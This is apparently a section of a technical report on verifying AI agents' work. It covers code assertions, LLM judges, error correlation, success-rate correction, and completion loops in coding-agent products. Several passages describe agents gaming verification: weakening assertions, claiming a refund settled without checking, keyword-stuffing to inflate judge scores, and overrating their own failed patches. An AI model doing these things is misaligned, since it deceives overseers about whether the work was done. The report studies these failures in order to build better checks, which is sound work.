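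Work with agents supports using a stronger judge. In Counsel, moving GPT-OSS-120B from low to high reasoning effort raised the number of real errors it found across both benchmarks from 266 to 362 and cut its false alarms from 187 to 68. In Hariharan and colleagues' tests, the same judge was best for every planner. Andrade and colleagues found that GPT-5 rejected more failed runs than weaker judges did when judging goal completion. But Yang and colleagues found that, on text, more capable models often had no less self-preference and sometimes had more.

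The evidence for using a judge from another family is weaker than the practice's popularity might suggest. Switching removes self-preference and family preference, which Awuni and colleagues measured at a few points on text. On agents' steps, Counsel found no consistent family effect, and agreement bias on completed runs persisted after the switch. If the other family's model is also a worse judge, the developer may lose more than they gain. In the planning tests, for instance, replacing GPT o4-mini with DeepSeek-R1 as judge of GPT o4-mini's plans would have lowered the F-score from 89.0 to 78.5.

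A panel combines judges from several model families so that no single model's preferences decide the outcome. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend using one when human ratings are unavailable. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to grade models' replies to requests that could endanger children. The researchers calibrated the panel against human ratings. GPT-5.4 is also one of the models being graded, so judges from two other developers assess its replies too.

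A panel's verdict can depend on which judges are on it. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel that had one judge from each of the four model families in their study to panels in which a judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. The winner differed in 18.5 percent of comparisons, although some of these differences arose because the judges' choices were unstable, not because they preferred their own family.

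These panel results come from judging text. When Andrade and colleagues tried majority votes on completed agent runs, the votes did little to reduce agreement bias. Judges from different families should share fewer mistakes than repeated verdicts from one model, but how many fewer has to be measured on the agent's own failures. The more mistakes two judges share, the less the second adds to the first. For example, if every judge on a panel read "refund" as "store credit", the panel would pass the run unanimously.

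## How should the three checks be combined, and what does a pass then mean?

An assertion that checks the payment provider's records for the refund would reject the store-credit run even if every judge on a panel passed it. So it makes sense to scan the tool output, run the assertions, and ask a model only about what code can't decide.

### A decision procedure

Before the run, someone has to list the criteria for success, taken from the request and any policy that applies to it, and write assertions for those that code can test. After the run, the verifier works through the list:

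```
verify(run, criteria):
  set every criterion to UNKNOWN

  # 1. Scan
  for each criterion that needs a tool call:
    if the last such call is missing or returned a definite error:
      set it to NOT MET

  # 2. Assert
  for each criterion with an assertion:
    set it to the assertion's result: MET, NOT MET or UNKNOWN

  # 3. Judge
  if no criterion is NOT MET:
    for each criterion without an assertion:
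      set it to the judge's result: MET, NOT MET or UNKNOWN

  if any criterion is NOT MET:  return REJECT
  if any criterion is UNKNOWN:  return UNDECIDED
  return ACCEPT
```

The scan can mark a criterion as failed or leave it undecided, but it can't mark one as met, because a reply without errors is weak evidence of success. An assertion's result replaces the scan's because the assertion reads the state directly. If the refund tool returned an error after the refund had gone through, the scan would report a failure, but the assertion would find the refund. The judge runs only if neither check has failed, which reduces the number of model calls. A developer who wants a full list of faults for the planner to repair can run the judge even after a failure.

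Order 4417 has three criteria: the customer has one settled refund of 60 dollars, the customer has received one email, and the email is accurate. The first two have assertions. On the day of the report the refund is pending, so its assertion returns "unknown". The email exists, but it says the refund has gone through, so the judge marks the third criterion as not met and the procedure rejects the run. If the email had said the refund was on its way, the result would have been "undecided" until the refund settled or failed. In the store-credit version, the first assertion fails and the procedure never calls the judge.

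The judge prompt in *OS-Themis* (2026), a system for assessing agents that operate graphical interfaces, also allows the verdict "uncertain" and requires the judge to specify the missing evidence. The software needs a rule for runs that get no valid verdict. In *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents with separate roles, this happened in 942 of 2,025 runs because of software errors, timeouts or unfinished verifiers. Those runs are undecided, but software that looks only for an explicit rejection would accept them all.

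The procedure can't repair a bad list of criteria, which is why Goal-Autopilot audited its plans before any work began.

### When the judge disagrees with a failed assertion

Suppose an assertion catches 80 of 100 failed runs, and a judge passes 20 percent of failed runs regardless of what the assertion found. If the judge could overrule the assertion's rejections, it would pass 16 of those 80 runs, and false passes would rise from 20 to 36. It would also pass some good runs that the assertion had wrongly rejected. But judges tend to accept failed work, and in the desktop tests by Wei and colleagues, the judge matched human verdicts less often than the state checks did.

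The judge's objection is still worth checking, because assertions are sometimes wrong. Before Wei and colleagues repaired their checks, the check was at fault in almost half of its disagreements with a model. A developer can settle a disagreement by testing the assertion itself. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026), a single-author position paper, recommends confirming that a check fails before a fix and passes after it. For order 4417, a developer could issue a correct refund by hand in a test copy of the shop and run the assertions on it. If an assertion fails because the developer forgot that a refund changes the day's sales total, that assertion is wrong.

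The developer then corrects the assertion and reruns it on the agent's work. A pass now means that the corrected assertion holds, regardless of the judge's opinion. The agent shouldn't make this correction itself, because it could weaken the assertion until its own work passes.

### One checker per task

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MobilePA-Bench*, avoid such disagreements by giving each task a single main checker. Their benchmark has 1,705 tasks for agents that plan work on a simulated phone. Each task gets one of these checkers before any model attempts it:

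- **Tool call:** code checks that the agent called the required tools with the right arguments in the right order. This suits tasks with a fixed sequence of operations.
- **State change:** code compares the change in the database with the expected change and rejects unrelated edits. This suits tasks that an agent can complete in several ways.
- **Agent behaviour:** a rubric covers actions such as asking a necessary question or handing work to another agent with the right information. Where models judge the result, two of them must both pass it.

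Because the checker is chosen in advance, nobody can pick the one that gives a model's output the best result. But a single checker covers only one kind of evidence, and the refund on order 4417 requires both a database change and an accurate email. Zhu and colleagues address part of this problem by adding further conditions. For example, in many tasks that depend on the user's stored preferences, the agent must also have retrieved the relevant records. Across 14 models, agents met the added conditions in an average of 74.0 percent of these memory tasks, and in 66.1 percent they also completed the task.

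Choosing a check for each criterion, as in the procedure above, handles mixed requests more directly. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which presents a tool for finding rule violations in run records, proposes dividing an agent's rules the same way. Code would check rules about form, such as a requirement for valid JSON, and a model would check rules that depend on meaning, such as a ban on subjective language.

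### The verification ladder

Macedo ranks checks on a ladder with five levels:

1. A deterministic check, such as an assertion or an exit code.
2. A rule applied to text, such as a required format.
3. A result from the field, such as a deployment or a customer's response, which is reliable but slow.
4. A model judge with a rubric.
5. A human who approves the result.

Only the first two levels can run immediately and unattended without relying on a model's opinion. Macedo mainly advises developers not to "pretend that level 4 is level 1", meaning they shouldn't report a model's opinion as a test result. Macedo also classified 50 published instructions for running coding agents in a loop by the main check each relied on. Level 1 or 2 checks were used in 35, level 3 in three, a model judge in 11 and a human in one. One person classified them all, and they all came from one public catalogue,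 so the shares don't describe agent use in general.

The ladder ranks checks by how objective and repeatable they are, not by how much they reveal about the goal. When the refund script failed and tee succeeded, the pipeline's exit code, a level 1 check, was 0 every time. A level 4 judge that read "refund not possible" in the output would have been right. The decision procedure therefore treats scans and assertions differently, although both can be at level 1. The bank's response to the refund is at level 3, and neither scans nor assertions can replace it on the day of the report.

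### VReAct's gates, judges and guards

Afoud and Wu built VReAct on the same principle: code runs first, and the judge receives only work that has passed the code's checks. They distinguish three components. A gate is a check written in ordinary code, which includes both scans and assertions. One gate checks that the answer to a "Who" question is a person or an organisation. A judge is a model call that answers a question no gate can. A guard controls the loop but doesn't assess correctness. One guard returns the stored result with a warning when the agent repeats a tool call.

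Their pilot compared five configurations on five questions. Each question required the agent to link four facts from a set of short paragraphs, most of which were irrelevant. Every component that needed a model used Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and several generations old.

| Configuration | Runs | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| ReAct with a planner | 10 | 0 | 10 |
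| Guards and gates | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Guards, gates and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Guards, gates, a planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Gates produced eight of the nine corrections and needed no model calls. A correction means that a check rejected an answer and the agent's next, different answer was accepted. The new answer could still be wrong. Gates rejected work 24 times, and the judges of answers three times. The judges' one correction came when the agent returned a literal placeholder that had passed all seven answer gates. Afoud and Wu later found that three lines of code could catch it. They suggest running a judge during development and writing a gate for each fault it repeatedly finds.

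The judge that reviewed plans rejected all five, usually because the plan did not guarantee that two descriptions referred to the same thing. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so the planner couldn't fix this by rewriting. The system then stopped planning and treated the question as a single task.

The configuration with judges answered four of seven questions, while the one with a planner and no judges answered one of ten. This difference doesn't show that the judges could tell good plans from bad, because a judge that rejected every plan without reading it would have done as well. Across all the runs with gates, the agent was right in 12 of the 15 runs without a plan and in only one of the 12 that followed one.

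One of the failed plans also shows that each step can pass its own check while the plan as a whole fails. The question was about an explorer of the continent where a certain man was born. The agent found the birthplace, then named the wrong person as a navigator connected with it. The next step was to find who had explored "the region" from the previous step, but that step had returned a person. Each answer had the right form and appeared in a source, so it passed the single-step checks. A check that compared what one step returned with what the next one needed would have stopped the run.

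The pilot can't show how much of the improvement came from verification. The configuration with guards and gates added both at once, and the plain agent typically failed by repeating the same search until it hit a limit. The guard against repeated calls could have prevented that by itself. Afoud and Wu acknowledge this and plan to test the two separately. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the second pass with guards and gates reproduced the first exactly, so its eight correct answers cover only four of the five questions.

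Afoud and Wu distrust their judges because the same model, at the same settings, had done the work and was reading the same tool output. They consider its agreement uninformative and its disagreement noise. The claim about agreement is too strong as a general rule, since a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra caught most of Codex's false claims in the robot tests, but it may well hold for a model as small as theirs. Afoud and Wu propose either a stronger judge or one that answers only narrow questions about evidence that code has already located, such as whether a given passage supports the answer.

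No run in the pilot ended with a confident wrong answer, so the pilot provides no estimate of false passes. Informal runs with larger models did produce such answers, and the judge rejected some that had passed every gate.

### What a judge adds to code

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the contribution of each check on a larger scale. Seven models each handled 120 simulated customer-service requests in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. In one task, a customer disputes a bank transaction. The agent must file the dispute correctly. Before asking the customer to confirm it, the agent must also explain that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it. The first check compares the final records with the expected result. The second uses code to check things like the order of events. In the third, GPT-5.6 Sol judges the conversation against a checklist.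 A run succeeds only if it passes all three.

Of the 840 runs, 582 ended with the right records, but only 116 passed every check. The other 466 are what Cao and colleagues would call corrupt successes. Yu and colleagues call them "false-passes", but this report uses that term differently. The judge alone rejected 329 of them, the code alone rejected 38, and both rejected 99. If the judge had been left out, 445 runs would have passed, compared with 154 if the code rules had been left out. The code therefore caught violations that the judge missed.

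When every check must pass, one strict check can determine the result. In a variant where GPT-5.4 submitted requests itself, one of 120 runs passed every check. When Yu and colleagues rescored the same runs without the checks on how the agent had submitted the request, 22 passed. A pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the checks used.

The pass-or-fail decision also has to take the judge's findings into account. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. In 220 test conversations, its judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about the shopping cart or order confirmation. The scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and the judge filed 113 of those 114 notes under brand voice.

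The final pass or fail did not depend on these scores. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed assertion, and all 220 passed. All 100 conversations had also passed in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The researchers work for a company and studied one product, and some of the judge's notes may have been false alarms. But it is easy to check other systems for the same fault by planting a known error and seeing whether the final verdict changes.

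### How errors combine

Suppose two checks each pass 20 percent of bad work, and a run must pass both. If their errors are independent, both pass a bad run 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. If their errors are correlated, the probability is

P(both pass) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the false-pass rate of each check and *ρ* is the correlation between their verdicts on bad work. It is 0 if one verdict reveals nothing about the other and 1 if the two always agree. With *ρ* = 0.6, the result is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 13.6 percent, more than three times the figure for independent checks.

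Requiring both checks to pass also rejects more good runs. If each check wrongly rejects 10 percent of good runs, independently of the other, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent pass both, so false rejections rise to 19 percent. Accepting a run when either check passes rejects fewer good runs but accepts more bad ones. A bad run is then caught only if both checks reject it, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time, and the other 36 percent pass. Letting the judge overrule the assertion gave the same 36 percent because it also accepts a run if either check does.

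| Rule | Correlation | False passes | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | – | 20% | 10% |
| Both must pass | 0 | 4% | 19% |
| Both must pass | 0.6 | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Either may pass | 0 | 36% | 1% |
| Either may pass | 0.6 | 26.4% | 6.4% |

The correlated rows assume the same correlation on good and bad work. The two values of 13.6 percent are a coincidence.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026), a single-author preprint, extends this to any number of checks. Each bad answer has its own probability *α* of fooling a check, perhaps 0.05 for an obvious mistake and 0.9 for a subtle one. The probability that a bad answer passes *k* checks is the average of *α*ᵏ over all bad answers. After the first few checks, most of the surviving errors have a high *α*, so each further check removes a smaller share of them.

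In one of Han's examples, half of the answers are correct, each check passes 30 percent of the wrong ones, and the correlation between checks is 0.3. If the checks were independent, 99.8 percent of the answers that passed five of them would be correct. With the correlation, 95.3 percent are correct, so wrong answers pass all five checks about 20 times as often as they would if the checks were independent. These examples assume that no check rejects a correct answer.

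Some errors may fool every check. If *g* is the share of runs that meet the goal and *b* is the share of failed runs that no check can catch, the share of passes that are correct can never exceed

*g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*)*b*).

Suppose an agent meets the goal in 30 percent of runs, and a tenth of its failures are store-credit refunds. If every check accepts those refunds because of the same misreading, at most 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.07) = 81 percent of passing runs will have met the goal, however many checks the developer adds. Adding checks also increases false rejections. Five independent checks that each reject 10 percent of good work together reject 41 percent of it. Han shows that extra checks can even make passes less reliable, if good answers that always pass are rarer than bad answers that always pass.

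Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but it agrees with a measurement by Kohli, which Han cites. Kohli found that nine leading judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes. *VStress* (2026) simulated majority votes among five verdicts that were each wrong 35 percent of the time. When the errors were independent, voting raised balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good work and the share of bad work judged correctly, from 66 to 77 percent. When the errors were strongly aligned, balanced accuracy fell to 65 percent.

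An assertion that queries the payment provider and a judge that reads the email will probably share fewer errors than two judges reading the same record. A developer can measure how correlated two checks' errors are by running both on the agent's own failures and counting how often both pass. Han warns against using artificial errors for this, because checks that catch those may still both miss the errors the agent makes.

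### What a pass means for a given agent

The verifier's precision, or how often a pass is right, depends on the agent's success rate *g* as well as on the verifier's own error rates. Let *s* be the share of good runs that the verifier passes and *f* the share of bad runs that it passes. In a large number of runs, a share *gs* are good and pass, and a share (1 − *g*)*f* are bad and pass. Bayes' rule then gives

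P(goal met | pass) = *gs* / (*gs* + (1 − *g*)*f*).

In Luo and colleagues' study, terminal agents' own checks passed, on average, about 90 percent of good work and about 39 percent of bad work. At those rates, if the agent meets the goal in 30 percent of runs, the formula gives 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.273), so about 50 percent of passes are correct. If the agent meets the goal in 80 percent of runs, the formula gives 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.078), or about 90 percent.

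Rejections, by contrast, become less reliable as the agent improves. The share of the verifier's rejections that are wrong rises from about 7 percent with the weaker agent to 40 percent with the stronger one, because the stronger agent produces less bad work to reject. A team that upgrades its agent and keeps the same verifier should therefore expect a larger share of rejections to be mistakes, and should be more careful about letting them trigger repairs.

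Measured error rates can be worse than in this example. Across the 1,083 runs with a valid verdict in *TeamBench*, the verifiers accepted 49.4 percent of bad work and rejected 6.6 percent of good work. At those rates, 45 percent of passes would be correct for an agent that succeeds in 30 percent of runs, and 88 percent would be correct for one that succeeds in 80 percent.

The judge in CXBench did much better but still illustrates the problem. An expert reviewed 120 runs, and the published rates imply that 27 followed the required process and 93 did not. The judge passed 23 of the 27 and 10 of the 93, a false-pass rate of 11 percent. Because so few runs had followed the process, those 10 false passes made up 30 percent of its 33 passes. Yu and colleagues had used these same runs to refine the judge, so its error rates on new runs may be higher.

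The formula also shows the effect of adding a second check. For the agent that succeeds in 30 percent of runs, a pass from one of the checks in the table above is correct 66 percent of the time. Requiring both checks to pass raises this to 90 percent if their errors are independent and 73 percent if the correlation between their errors is 0.6. Accepting a pass from either check lowers it to 54 percent if the errors are independent.

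### Correcting a success rate

Teams often report the share of runs that a judge passed as the agent's success rate. That share, *p*, mixes correct and false passes:

*p* = *gs* + (1 − *g*)*f*.

Solving for the true success rate gives

*g* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. If the verifier with *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.39 passes 60 percent of an agent's runs, the corrected success rate is (0.60 − 0.39) / 0.51, or 41 percent.

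The corrected rate depends heavily on *s* and *f*, which have to be measured on runs whose true outcome is known. If the verifier passes 50 percent of this agent's bad work instead of 39, the corrected rate is 25 percent, and if it passes 30 percent, the corrected rate is 50 percent. A judge that rejects runs that stopped with an error but passes store-credit runs will have a low *f* for an agent that often crashes and a high *f* for one that often misreads requests. Error rates measured on one agent, or on a public benchmark, may therefore be badly wrong for another agent.

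*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a case where a judge ranked two models in the wrong order. On biology questions from an exam benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95 percent interval from 19 to 49. The correction made the estimate worse, and the interval wrongly suggested that Gemma was clearly less accurate.

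Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. It was this wide because the denominator, *s* − *f*, was only about 0.09 for Gemma, which turns an error of one point in the pass rate into an error of 11 points in the result. If a verifier passes everything, like the one for the ordering agent, *s* and *f* are equal and the formula divides by zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can then recover the true defect rate.

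Too few labels cause a similar problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled examples of recommendations outside the catalogue for its film data, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Even a sample that looks large enough can contain few failures. If an agent succeeds in 80 percent of runs, 100 labelled runs include only about 20 failures. If the judge passes eight of those, its estimated *f* is 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 22 to 61 percent. With *s* at 0.9 and a pass rate of 80 percent, the corrected success rate could then be between 66 and 85 percent.

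Fiedler found that a different estimator, PPI++, usually behaved better. It starts from the success rate in the labelled runs and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the unlabelled and labelled runs. Suppose 42 percent of the labelled runs succeeded, and the judge passed 58 percent of the labelled runs and 60 percent of the unlabelled ones. With a fraction of one half, the estimate is 42 + 0.5 × 2 = 43 percent. The fraction shrinks as the judge gets worse, so a poor judge has little effect on the estimate. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

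The labelled runs should be a random sample of the agent's recent work, including runs that the verifier rejected. State checks or people can label them, but people shouldn't see the verifier's verdict first. In the study of recommendations, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which may have biased the labels towards it. With labels from such a sample, the developer can treat the whole procedure as one verifier and count how often its final "accept" is wrong, without estimating correlations between the three checks. Undecided runs should be reported separately. If a procedure accepts 60 of 100 runs, rejects 30 and leaves 10 undecided, excluding the undecided runs raises the apparent pass rate from 60 to 67 percent.

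## What happens when the verdict decides whether the agent stops?

A verifier that runs once, after the agent has finished, gives someone a verdict to read. In a completion loop, the verdict also controls the agent:

```
repeat:
  the agent works until it ends its turn
  the judge compares the evidence with the condition
  if the judge passes the work:  stop as COMPLETE
  if the run has hit a limit:    stop as UNFINISHED
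  the judge's reason becomes the agent's next instruction
```

After a rejection on order 4417, the agent may correct the email or issue a second refund. A false pass ends the run before anyone finds the error.

### Who judges in five products

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user starts a loop by typing /goal and a condition, which also serves as the first instruction. After each turn, the software sends the condition and the conversation to a small, fast model, which returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible" with a short reason. This model can't call tools, so it can read a test result that Claude printed but can't run the test or open a file.

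OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a /goal command, which Willison (2026) reported on 30 April 2026 in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*. The command has no separate judge. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the model that did the work compares the goal with the files, test results and other evidence, then marks the goal complete. It can run another test first, which Claude Code's judge can't do. But it judges its own work in its own conversation, and Khullar and colleagues saw models overrate their wrong patches under that arrangement. The guide requires concrete evidence, not a belief that the work is probably done. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* is less strict and says Codex stops when it is "confident" that it has reached the stopping condition.

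OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a judge search the transcript for file contents, command output or test results that prove the goal is complete. If something is missing, OpenHands sends the agent the judge's list of what it still has to show. If the verdict can't be parsed, OpenHands treats the goal as incomplete. The judge doesn't receive the agent's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), on the assumption that it contains no evidence about the goal. For order 4417, a shop might well put its refund policy in the system prompt, and a judge without the policy could accept store credit.

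Strands Agents' *GoalLoop* is a component for developers who build their own agents. By default, it creates the judge from the agent's own model. A developer can instead supply a function, such as one that runs a test suite, to judge the result without a model.

Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, can combine both kinds of check. According to *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, the user can add shell commands that must succeed before the judge runs. If one fails, its output becomes the agent's next instruction. The judge reads only the goal, a list of running background processes, and about the last four kilobytes of the agent's final reply. Without a shell command that queries the payment provider, the judge would have little evidence of the refund besides the agent's own claim that it went through.

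| Product | Judge | What the judge sees | What ends the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A small, fast model | Condition and conversation | "Met", "impossible", an error the user must fix, or several turns without tool use |
| Codex | The working model | Its whole thread, and any checks it runs | The model marks the goal complete, or a blocker, a budget limit or the user stops it |
| OpenHands | A separate model call, possibly to the same model | Transcript without the system prompt | A "complete" verdict or a cap on rounds |
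| Strands | The agent's model, in a separate judge agent | The latest response and, judging by the example code, the conversation | A pass, or a limit if the developer set one |
| Hermes | The agent's main model, in a separate call | Goal, end of the last reply, background processes | "Done", "blocked", a command that keeps failing, or 20 turns |

These are defaults, and users can choose another judge model in Claude Code, OpenHands, Strands and Hermes. A small judge is cheap enough to run after every turn, but in Andrade and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 mini rejected only about half as many failed runs as GPT-5. Anthropic doesn't report in its documentation how often its small model is wrong.

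### How false passes accumulate

Let *f* be the chance that the judge passes bad work in one round. If the work stays bad and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one false pass in *n* rounds is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The loop stops at the first pass, so a single false pass ends the run. If *f* is 5 percent, the chance of at least one false pass in 20 rounds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If *f* is 13 percent, the rate GPT-5 reached with Self-Grounded Verification, the chance is already 50 percent after five rounds.

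This calculation assumes that the agent never repairs the work. Suppose instead that it does so after a rejection with probability *r*, that it never breaks good work, and that the judge eventually accepts good work. In each round, a bad run ends in a false pass with probability *f*, becomes good with probability (1 − *f*)*r*, or stays bad. With no limit on rounds, the chance that it ends in a false pass is

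*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*r*).

If *f* is 5 percent, 21 percent of runs that start badly end in a false pass when the agent repairs the work one time in five, and 72 percent do when it repairs the work one time in fifty. A pass from the same judge is therefore much less reliable on tasks the agent can hardly do. A pass in round 15 is also more suspect than a pass in round 1, because the tasks that last that long are mostly ones the agent struggles with.

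In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied a simpler loop, which generates a fresh solution each time until one passes a set of tests. They found that accuracy has a ceiling no matter how much computing power is available, because more attempts don't make the tests better at rejecting wrong solutions. When they counted the harm from accepting wrong solutions, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

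### Why the rounds aren't independent

If the judge gets a verdict wrong and the agent resubmits the same work, the judge will probably make the same mistake again. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) treats a judge's verdicts on different answers as independent because each query has a fresh context. A fresh context stops one verdict from influencing the next, but the model can still make the same mistake in every query.

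*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between repeated votes on LLMBar, a test in which judges compare answers. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for juries made of one Qwen3 model and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries made of one MiniMax model. These votes were on text, not agent runs, but they show how far off a calculation that assumes independence can be. If bad work varies in how easily it fools the judge, as in Han's model, and the false-pass rate follows a beta distribution with an average of 5 percent and a correlation of 0.7 between rounds, the chance of a false pass in 20 rounds is 11 percent. It would be 64 percent if the rounds were independent.

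The lower figure applies only if the agent keeps submitting the same work. In a completion loop, the agent reads the judge's objection and changes something. Suppose the judge rejects the refund because "the transcript does not confirm that the refund has settled". The agent can query the payment provider, or it can write "I have confirmed that the refund has settled" without checking. A judge that looks for confirmation may accept that claim, although only the agent's description of the work has changed.

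*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a case of this in a system that automatically rewrites the prompt of an agent that looks for software defects. The judge gave high scores to explanations containing certain keywords, so the system changed the prompt to make the agent wrap every explanation in standard text full of them. The score rose, but the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes the same pattern in a loop between two models, where the judge's score kept rising while the quality of the work fell.

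Mistaken rejections can also do harm. *COBALT* (2026) gave models faulty test results and found that they often changed their code to satisfy the faulty tests. An agent whose correct work is rejected may likewise spoil it, and the judge may then approve the spoiled version.

Strands lets developers restart the agent from its original state after each rejection, so that it sees only the first request and the latest feedback. This gives it less chance to learn the judge's preferences over many rounds. But the restart resets only the agent's memory and doesn't undo its actions. An agent that has already refunded order 4417 could start again with no record of the refund and issue a second one.

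### When the judge never accepts

A loop can also keep running because no result would satisfy its stopping condition. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the security company used Codex in a joint project with OpenAI. One of the company's worst goals was "find bugs in [X]". Codex couldn't determine when it was done, so it kept running and reported bugs with no practical importance.

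In other cases the condition is clear, but the judge can't access the evidence or is broken. OpenHands and Hermes both continue if the verdict is unreadable. This avoids a false pass, but a judge that never returns a readable verdict will keep the agent working until it reaches a limit.

That limit has to apply to the whole loop, a point that *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) makes about infinite loops in agent software. A cap of 50 tool calls per turn doesn't help if the judge can start any number of turns. Strands sets no limit on attempts or time by default, although it warns the developer. If a time limit is set, it takes effect only between attempts, so a run can exceed it by the length of one attempt. Hermes has a limit of 20 turns, but it resets the count each time the user resumes the goal.

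Some loops detect a lack of progress before they reach the limit. Claude Code stops when the agent answers the judge for several turns without using a tool. The terminal agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) looks for repeated calls with identical arguments. Its developers added this check after agents kept trying to read a file that didn't exist, and a cap on steps was too coarse to catch the repetition.

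Reaching a limit must not count as success. *openJiuwen* (2026), which describes a framework for coding agents, separates the two formally. After each attempt *t*, an evaluator returns a verdict *Φ*ₜ of "continue", "complete" or "blocked", and *g* is 1 if the run has reached a limit. The run stops at the first *t* for which

*Φ*ₜ ≠ continue, or *g* = 1.

The software can then report which of the two stopped it. Codex makes the same distinction. When the budget runs out, the agent should summarise its progress and what is blocking it. *Codex Source Dive (II)*, Shi's reading of the program's source code, gives the example of a goal to cut a web shop's response time from 180 to 120 milliseconds. The budget runs out when the response time has reached 130, so the goal is "budget-limited" and not complete.

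In Claude Code, it is easier to confuse finishing the work with running out of turns. Anthropic advises users to limit a run by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, and the judge decides from the conversation whether the run has reached that limit. Because the clause is part of the condition, 20 unsuccessful turns would seem to satisfy it, and the software records a satisfied condition as an achieved goal. Anyone who counts achieved goals should check whether the agent did the work or ran out of turns.

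An early stop can be the right result, but the judge shouldn't just take the agent's word that a task is impossible. Hermes returns "blocked" if the agent explains that it can't reach the goal, then pauses so the user can change the goal or resume the run. When Trail of Bits found that Codex sometimes came back with "no bugs found", the company began stating in its goals that this was not a reason to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of how coding agents end their runs, suggests testing whether a report that a task is impossible names the condition the agent ran into and cites evidence from that run. The study checks both by matching words, so it can't verify every claim, but the test would reject a bare claim of impossibility.

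### A condition for order 4417

A judge that can only read the conversation needs a condition whose evidence will appear there. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives "Finish the project" as an example of a poor condition, because the agent can satisfy it by claiming to have finished. Anthropic recommends specifying a measurable end state, how to prove it has been reached, and any constraints on how the agent reaches it.

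"Refund order 4417 and tell the customer" has the same weakness as "Finish the project". A better version, with invented commands, would be:

```
GOAL     Order 4417 has exactly one refund, for 60.00 dollars, to the
         card that paid for it. The customer has one accurate email.
PROOF    After the last change, run "refunds list --order 4417" and
         "mail show --order 4417". Print the full output of both.
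         The refund's status is "succeeded", and the email agrees.
NEVER    Issue a second refund or change any other order.
PENDING  If the status is "pending", take no further payment action.
         Report the refund number and say that it is unconfirmed.
```

The phrase "to the card that paid for it" rules out store credit. The proof has to come after the last change, because the agent could have altered the state since an earlier query. Printing the whole email lets the judge compare its wording with the refund's status.

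The last line covers a pending refund, which fits none of Claude Code's three verdicts. The refund is neither "met" nor "impossible", but "not yet met" starts another turn when the agent has nothing useful to do for days. Hermes has a fourth verdict, "wait", which pauses the loop for a set time or until a background process finishes, with a 30-minute limit on process waits. For a bank transfer, the software should end the run as unconfirmed and start a new check when the payment provider reports a change.

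Even this condition relies on a model to read the output correctly and on the agent to print what the payment provider returned. A script that queries the provider directly is safer. Claude Code can run one through a Stop hook, a program that executes whenever the agent tries to end its turn. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), agents speed up programs for graphics processors, and a Stop hook builds the program, tests its output and times it. If any requirement fails, the hook sends the agent back to work with a list of the failures. The one time the hook left the verdict to a model, the model accepted a premature claim of success, and a person had to overturn it.

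The same work found that the condition must hold for every case, not just on average, because otherwise the agent does well on easy cases and neglects the rest. If a shop asked for 50 refunds of $60, a check that the total was $3,000 would pass even if one customer received $120 and another received nothing.

A model can help find such gaps before the run. Trail of Bits has Codex draft each goal, list the ways a lazy agent could satisfy it, and then close those loopholes. Codex also tended to skip parts of a codebase it was told to read in full, so the company built a tool that records which lines Codex has read.

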